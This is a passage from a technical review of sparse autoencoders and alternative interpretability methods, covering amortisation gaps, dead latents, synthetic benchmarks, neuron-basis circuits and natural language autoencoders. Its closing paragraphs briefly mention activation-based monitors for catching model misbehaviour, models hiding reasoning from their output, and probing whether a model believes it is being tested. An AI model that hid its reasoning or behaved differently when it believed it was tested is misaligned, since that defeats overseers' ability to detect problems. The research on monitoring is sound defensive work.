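On Gemma, the FISTA dictionary beat a TopK SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. The gain over raw activations was only 0.2 percentage points on each model. These results show that FISTA, the slower method, works with 16,384 latents, but they are weak evidence that its directions are better, because a probe can combine many imperfect latents. The tasks also don't include held-out combinations of concepts, where the SAEs' weaknesses were clearest on the artificial data.

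### What a single pass can't compute

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as amortised sparse inference, meaning that the encoder applies one learned rule to every activation instead of solving a separate problem for each. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder has this gap whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

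Their argument is short. Suppose an encoder with a ReLU must return the exact strengths of features A and B. When only B is present, the reading for A has to be zero or negative, or the ReLU will let a false value through. Say it is −0.3. Readings add up, so when A and B are both present with strength 1, the reading for A is 0.7 instead of 1. The reading for A when only B is present must therefore be exactly zero, and the same applies to every pair of features. That takes at least as many dimensions as features. (The proof leaves out the encoder's bias, but they state that the result extends to encoders with one.)

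The theorem shows that the encoder cannot exactly recover every possible sparse code. It does not show that the encoder fails on many inputs or that its errors are large.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer matched the true feature strengths almost 10% better than a standard one. A separate search for each activation did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding and the encoder with an extra layer both found directions about 10% closer to the true ones than the SAE. The ranking was the same when some features were much more common than others, though sparse coding had a smaller lead.

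This suggests how the encoder gap could lead to wrong dictionaries. During training, the decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so the encoder's mistakes can make the decoder learn the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a better search only after training, when the dictionary was already fixed, so their result doesn't rule out the encoder as the original cause of the errors.

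However, a stronger encoder isn't always better. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to an SAE's encoder in a three-feature example, the SAE recovered combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly but mapped every new combination onto familiar ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found another problem with matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation that earlier latents don't explain. On SynthSAEBench, these SAEs reconstructed activations best of the five types tested, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, explained variance rose and the match got worse. They infer that the search exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

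Matching pursuit is also less accurate than FISTA when feature directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and true strengths of 1 and 0.8, matching pursuit gives the first a weight of 1.4, because part of the second feature lies along it, and then gives the second only 0.6. FISTA adjusts both weights together and would find the true values apart from some shrinkage.

On SynthSAEBench, linear probes trained with labels detect the more common features better than any SAE does. A probe with a threshold has the same form as a standard ReLU encoder, so an encoder that detects these features well exists, but SAE training doesn't find it. The form of the encoder therefore isn't the main obstacle.

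Better encoders had mixed results on GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9, using a standard encoder, an encoder with an extra layer, and classical sparse coding. The extra layer improved reconstruction slightly and raised the median interpretability score from about 0.6 to 0.83, but it left 22% of the latents unused, twice as many as with the standard encoder. Classical sparse coding also scored about 0.6 and reconstructed the activations worst, which they blame partly on a poorly tuned implementation.

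### Latents that never switch on

An unused latent, often called a dead latent, is one that is never or almost never active. ReLU SAEs produce them because a latent whose reading is negative on every input always outputs zero, so a small change in its encoder weights doesn't affect the loss. Training therefore leaves those weights unchanged, and the latent stays off. Early SAE training methods periodically reset such latents to new directions. Many later methods add a loss term that trains unused latents to reconstruct what the others leave out.

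*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that these remedies treat a symptom. When dictionary directions overlap strongly, a slight change in the activation can greatly change the best code under an L1 penalty. A one-layer encoder can't follow such changes, and some of its latents stop activating.

One test used data with 1,024 features, 16 of them active, in 256 dimensions. All methods worked reasonably well when the feature directions were independent. When the directions all shared a large component, with cosines of about 0.9 between them, more than 95% of TopK's latents were unused, leaving at most about 50 in use. The method Chaudhry and colleagues propose, which adds a penalty on squared latent values and adapts the L1 penalty to each latent, still left about 41% unused.

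That comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the extra loss term that TopK normally relies on. Cosines of 0.9 between all pairs of features are also extreme. But even with the extra term, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many unused latents on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 15. Most of these latents did activate occasionally, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Giving each group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE its own version of the extra term left fewer unused.

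Unused latents waste capacity, but an SAE can use all its latents and still learn the wrong features. Matching pursuit SAEs had no unused latents on SynthSAEBench but still matched the features poorly. Only about 0.1% of latents were unused in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models.

### How close is synthetic data to the real thing?

A failure on artificial data is evidence about language models only if the data aren't much harder than real activations. One way to compare difficulty is to divide the number of dimensions by k ln(m/k), which is roughly the number of dimensions nonlinear recovery needs when k of m features are active. The last row assumes that Gemma has as many features as a typical SAE has latents.

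| Data | Features | Active | Dimensions | k ln(m/k) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 101 | 1.0 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one setting | 100 | 10 | 47 | 23 | 2.0 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, larger test | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 78 | 2.6 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 210 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | 80 | 2,304 | 546 | 4.2 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA with the true dictionary begins to work almost perfectly at a ratio of about 2. By that standard, the data of Korznikov and colleagues have only half the dimensions needed. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only make the task harder, since their features are independent. Correlations between features would make it harder, but real activations may also have a higher ratio, which would make it easier. Nobody knows how many features Gemma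 has or how many are active at once, but with a million features and 280 active, its ratio would also be 1.

SynthSAEBench is the most detailed attempt at realism among these. It arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees. Within a tree, a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Features are also correlated across trees, and some are far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the crowding of the directions so that the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

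The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents for these 16,384 features, because real SAEs are probably too small as well. This makes it harder to tell whether errors come from the training algorithm or from the SAE's size, since hedging would move the learned directions away from the true ones even with a perfect training algorithm. For comparison, Chanin built an oracle of the same size that contains the 4,096 most common directions and returns their exact strengths.

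Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark is realistic because the types of SAE rank in much the same order on it as on language models, and supervised probes beat them all in both settings. The order also stayed much the same when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. That makes the benchmark useful for choosing between training methods, but the same order could have different causes in a language model.

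They also claim that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the linearity assumption. The experiments support only part of this claim. They show that SAEs can fail even when features are perfectly linear, so an SAE's failure on a language model is weak evidence against linearity. But the experiments can't show that the language model's features are linear, and any nonlinearity could cause additional errors.

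Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real activations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include. They hope to add curved features, a known omission, but expect that scoring an SAE on them will be difficult.

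## Do methods built on other assumptions do better?

Some researchers have responded to the failures of standard SAEs by turning to methods that make different assumptions. Some of them keep the SAE but change its encoder. Others replace single directions with subspaces or curves, study the network's own neurons, or describe activations in words.

### Which features can an encoder isolate?

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the form of an SAE's encoder limits which features it can find. They describe SAE training as two nested problems. The outer problem is ordinary sparse coding. The inner problem allows only the codes that the encoder can produce. The encoder first computes its readings, v = W_enc x + b_enc, and then returns the point nearest to v in a fixed set S:

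z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For a ReLU SAE, S contains every list of non-negative numbers. For a TopK SAE, it contains only those lists with at most k non-zero entries. If the readings are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, ReLU returns 0.9, 0.4 and 0, while TopK with k = 1 returns 0.9, 0 and 0.

S shapes the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A latent matches a feature only if its region contains the activations with that feature and no others. Hindupur and colleagues designed the SAE in the last row of the table.

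| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Features it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a linear probe can separate from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from a point | Those that differ in angle and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | The neighbourhood of a learned point | Those that lie at a distance from one another |

The requirement in the first row is stricter than the linearity assumption. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the middle feature has its own direction, but no linear probe can detect it. No single ReLU latent can isolate it either. A TopK latent can, if only one feature is active at a time.

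Hindupur and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data in which each cluster stood for a feature. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a far cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on a near one.

A second dataset had five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, which also lets the number of active latents vary.

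SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, is meant to handle both cases. It learns a point wᵢ for each latent and computes

z = sparsemax( −λ‖x − wᵢ‖² )

Sparsemax returns the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the readings 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The number of active latents can differ between inputs, and a larger λ makes the code sparser.

Suppose three SpaDE latents have their points at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin along the same line, and λ is 1. An activation at distance 2 then activates only the middle latent, and one at 2.25 gives the middle latent 0.75 and the outer one 0.25. No ReLU latent could respond to the middle position alone. Separating the positions helps if they stand for three different features, but if they are three strengths of the same feature, SpaDE has split one linear feature into three latents.

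The distances are less of a departure from a standard encoder than they seem. Expanding the square gives

−‖x − wᵢ‖² = 2wᵢ·x − ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every latent, and adding the same constant to all of sparsemax's inputs doesn't change its output. The readings are therefore still linear functions of the activation plus a bias, and SpaDE's flexibility comes from the competition between latents.

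SpaDE also did well on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, an image model, its best latents matched ten classes of photographs more closely than the other SAEs' best latents did, and matched four of the ten perfectly.

These tests suit SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one class, a restriction that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. Text can combine features freely, such as a topic and a language. With ten topics and ten languages, an additive model needs 20 directions, but a method that assigns each activation to a neighbourhood may need 100 points, one for each combination. The image experiment also used only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations, so it didn't test superposition. One could test SpaDE's assumption by checking whether its latent for a topic stays active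 when the language of the text changes.

### Choosing latents one after another

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep the single directions but replace the one-pass encoder with matching pursuit. At each step, the encoder picks the direction d that best matches r, the part of the activation not yet explained, and subtracts its contribution. If d has length 1, the squared error becomes

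‖r_new‖² = ‖r‖² − (d·r)²

The error therefore never rises from one step to the next, and users can stop the search earlier or later without retraining the SAE. A TopK SAE, by contrast, often gets worse when k differs from its training value.

The design is meant for hierarchies of features. Costa and colleagues build on evidence that a general feature and its more specific versions have perpendicular directions, while specific features at the same level can overlap, an arrangement they call conditional orthogonality. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "dog" (0, 1, 0) and "cat" (0, 0.8, 0.6), and a text about a dog produces the activation (1, 0.7, 0). An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gets 1, 0.7 and 0.56, so "cat" appears active too. Matching pursuit first takes "animal", which leaves (0, 0.7, 0). It then takes "dog" with a value of 0.7, which leaves zero,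 so "cat" stays inactive.

A test of the matching-pursuit SAE used artificial data with features arranged in a tree, and varied how similar the features within a level were. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the similarities within levels and the right angles between levels, but the other types, even Matryoshka SAEs, did not. On models that process both images and text, the matching-pursuit SAE found features shared by the two kinds of input.

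However, the tree data had the right angles built in. Matching-pursuit SAEs matched the true features poorly on SynthSAEBench, whose feature trees are more crowded and correlated, so their advantage on hierarchies may disappear under heavy superposition.

Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are both active at strength 1 and the dictionary contains a merged direction halfway between them. The merged direction gives a reading of 1.41, while each separate direction gives 1, so the search picks the merged one first and needs one step instead of two.

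Costa and colleagues also argue that the method can find features that a linear probe can't detect, because the remainder after the first step is a nonlinear function of the activation. This works for features with overlapping directions, but not for every nonlinear code. In the simplified recurrent network that stored two tokens along a single direction, the first step would remove everything along that direction, including all information about the second token.

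One can test directly whether language models have conditionally orthogonal features by measuring the angles between general and specific features. Random directions are nearly perpendicular too, so right angles between general and specific features would be evidence only if features at the same level of generality were clearly less perpendicular.

### Subspaces and curves

A category such as animals has many members, and a single direction may not be enough to represent all of them. One alternative is an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin:

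b + Lq

Here b is an offset, the columns of L are a few perpendicular directions, and q can be any list of coordinates. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a two-dimensional region of this kind.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six categories (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models. Several of the methods fit an affine subspace to activations from texts about the category. They set the offset b to the average of these activations and find the linear part L in different ways, for instance with PCA or from the weights of a linear probe.

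Two other methods use different shapes. A mixture of factor analysers, which uses no labels, divides activation space into many regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. Spline fitting draws a smooth curve through the average activations, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for weekdays and months. It works only for values with a natural order, so the benchmark could apply it to days and years but not to animals.

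To compare such different shapes, Appapogu and colleagues sampled points from each one and used them for steering. They gave a model a neutral prompt and moved its activation h part of the way towards a sampled point s:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α shrank as the model wrote more. A good representation of animals should make the model write only about animals, and different samples should cover many kinds of animal.

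Affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and they covered more members of each category. Most of this advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions in L. Curves were competitive with the best methods where they applied. No method consistently beat prompting the model to write about the category.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage. Appapogu and colleagues selected the latents that best predicted the category, set the offset to zero and drew each latent's weight from a normal distribution centred on zero. About half of the weights were therefore negative, although a latent's value never is. With five latents, only about one sample in 32 would have had all positive weights. An affine method starts from a typical activation for the category, so a sample stays near that activation even when its coordinates are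 negative. Sampling from the latent values that the SAE produces would be a fairer test.

Most of the subspace and curve methods can't replace an SAE, because someone has to choose the category and collect examples first. They also assume that the points between known examples are meaningful. One can test this by leaving some animals out of the fitting data and checking whether samples ever produce them. The mixture of factor analysers needs no labels, but it assigns activations to regions instead of adding up features, so it could need a separate region for each combination of topic and language. If moving from English to French shifts every region by the same vector, the additive model gives a shorter description.

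### Interactions between features

A decoder could go beyond the additive model by including a term for each pair of latents:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ

The direction dᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active. A dictionary of 73,728 latents has about 2.7 billion pairs, so the decoder would have to build the pair directions from a much smaller set of shared vectors.

An interaction is hard to distinguish from an ordinary feature that represents the combination. If latents are either on or off, a third latent with direction dᵢⱼ, active only when both i and j are, gives exactly the same reconstruction. The two accounts differ only when strengths vary, because doubling both strengths multiplies the interaction term by four. A decoder with interactions therefore has to beat an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters, and its extra terms should grow with the product of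 the strengths.

Bhalla and colleagues regrouped latents using a different kind of interaction, couplings that describe which latents are active together and leave the decoder additive. There is little direct evidence on how features combine, but the number-comparison experiments in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* support plain addition in one case.

### The network's own neurons

All SAEs assume that a learned dictionary is easier to interpret than the network's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this by looking for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on one task. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced every component outside it with its average value and measured how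 much of the model's preference for the right form remained:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

They also replaced the circuit itself and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the output of each feed-forward layer, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' values before this mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance then made the circuits as sparse as those made of SAE latents. It multiplies the change in the neuron's value between the singular and plural sentences by the slope of the score, calculated with the model's nonlinear steps held fixed. With this method, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 such neurons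 in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect results.

The score depends only on the choice between two verb forms, so a sparse circuit can leave out many neurons that are active on the same sentence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.

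That left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, so researchers have more neurons to examine per token in a larger model.

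Sparse neurons are useful for interpretation only if people can understand them. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's values) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. The essay also revisits InceptionV1, an image network that provided early examples of polysemantic neurons. After changes to the network's architecture, but not its size or training data, nearly all neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that superposition didn't cause the confusing neurons in that network.

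For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its activity looks polysemantic. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

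This result is compatible with superposition. A neuron could contribute to one feature in legal texts and to an unrelated one in recipes, but almost never to both at once. Ruling out such sharing requires comparing a neuron's role across contexts. Tigges and colleagues did this by tracing which components activate each neuron and which use its output. They found that most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

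Using neurons also doesn't avoid the linearity assumption. The neurons' contributions add up exactly by construction, but this doesn't establish what each neuron's direction means. Shone and Dunlap interpret the directions with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that still uses a single linear map for each layer. If a direction's effect depends strongly on the rest of the activation, such a map will misrepresent that effect. Switching the neuron off in different contexts tests this directly.

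*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder has neither a dictionary nor a limit on the number of active features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average of

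‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, giving higher rewards to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Before this stage, both copies learn from summaries of the text up to the activation's position. A penalty during training keeps the descriptions readable.

Training on summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full procedure raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. These figures aren't comparable with those for SAEs on Gemma, because the models differ and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1.

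Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A verbalizer that copied out the preceding text would probably allow an accurate reconstruction, because the reconstructor contains the original model's early layers and could process that text again. But the copied text wouldn't explain what the model had done with it.

The method assumes that words can express what an activation represents, and that the verbalizer reports this content instead of guessing. The second assumption sometimes fails. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but can contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

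Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether it reflects something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time. This step relies on adding a vector, but the vector is specific to one activation and needn't represent "mouse" anywhere else.

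The descriptions have also led to findings that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. For properties they couldn't trace to training data, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, they could only check that the descriptions changed as expected when they made the test more or less realistic. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would show how much a fluent verbalizer can write about activations from a network that has learned nothing.

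Much of the early work on SAEs took place at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that can help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

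Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical and don't include a test that refuted linearity or sparsity. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their output. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents that have already happened. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
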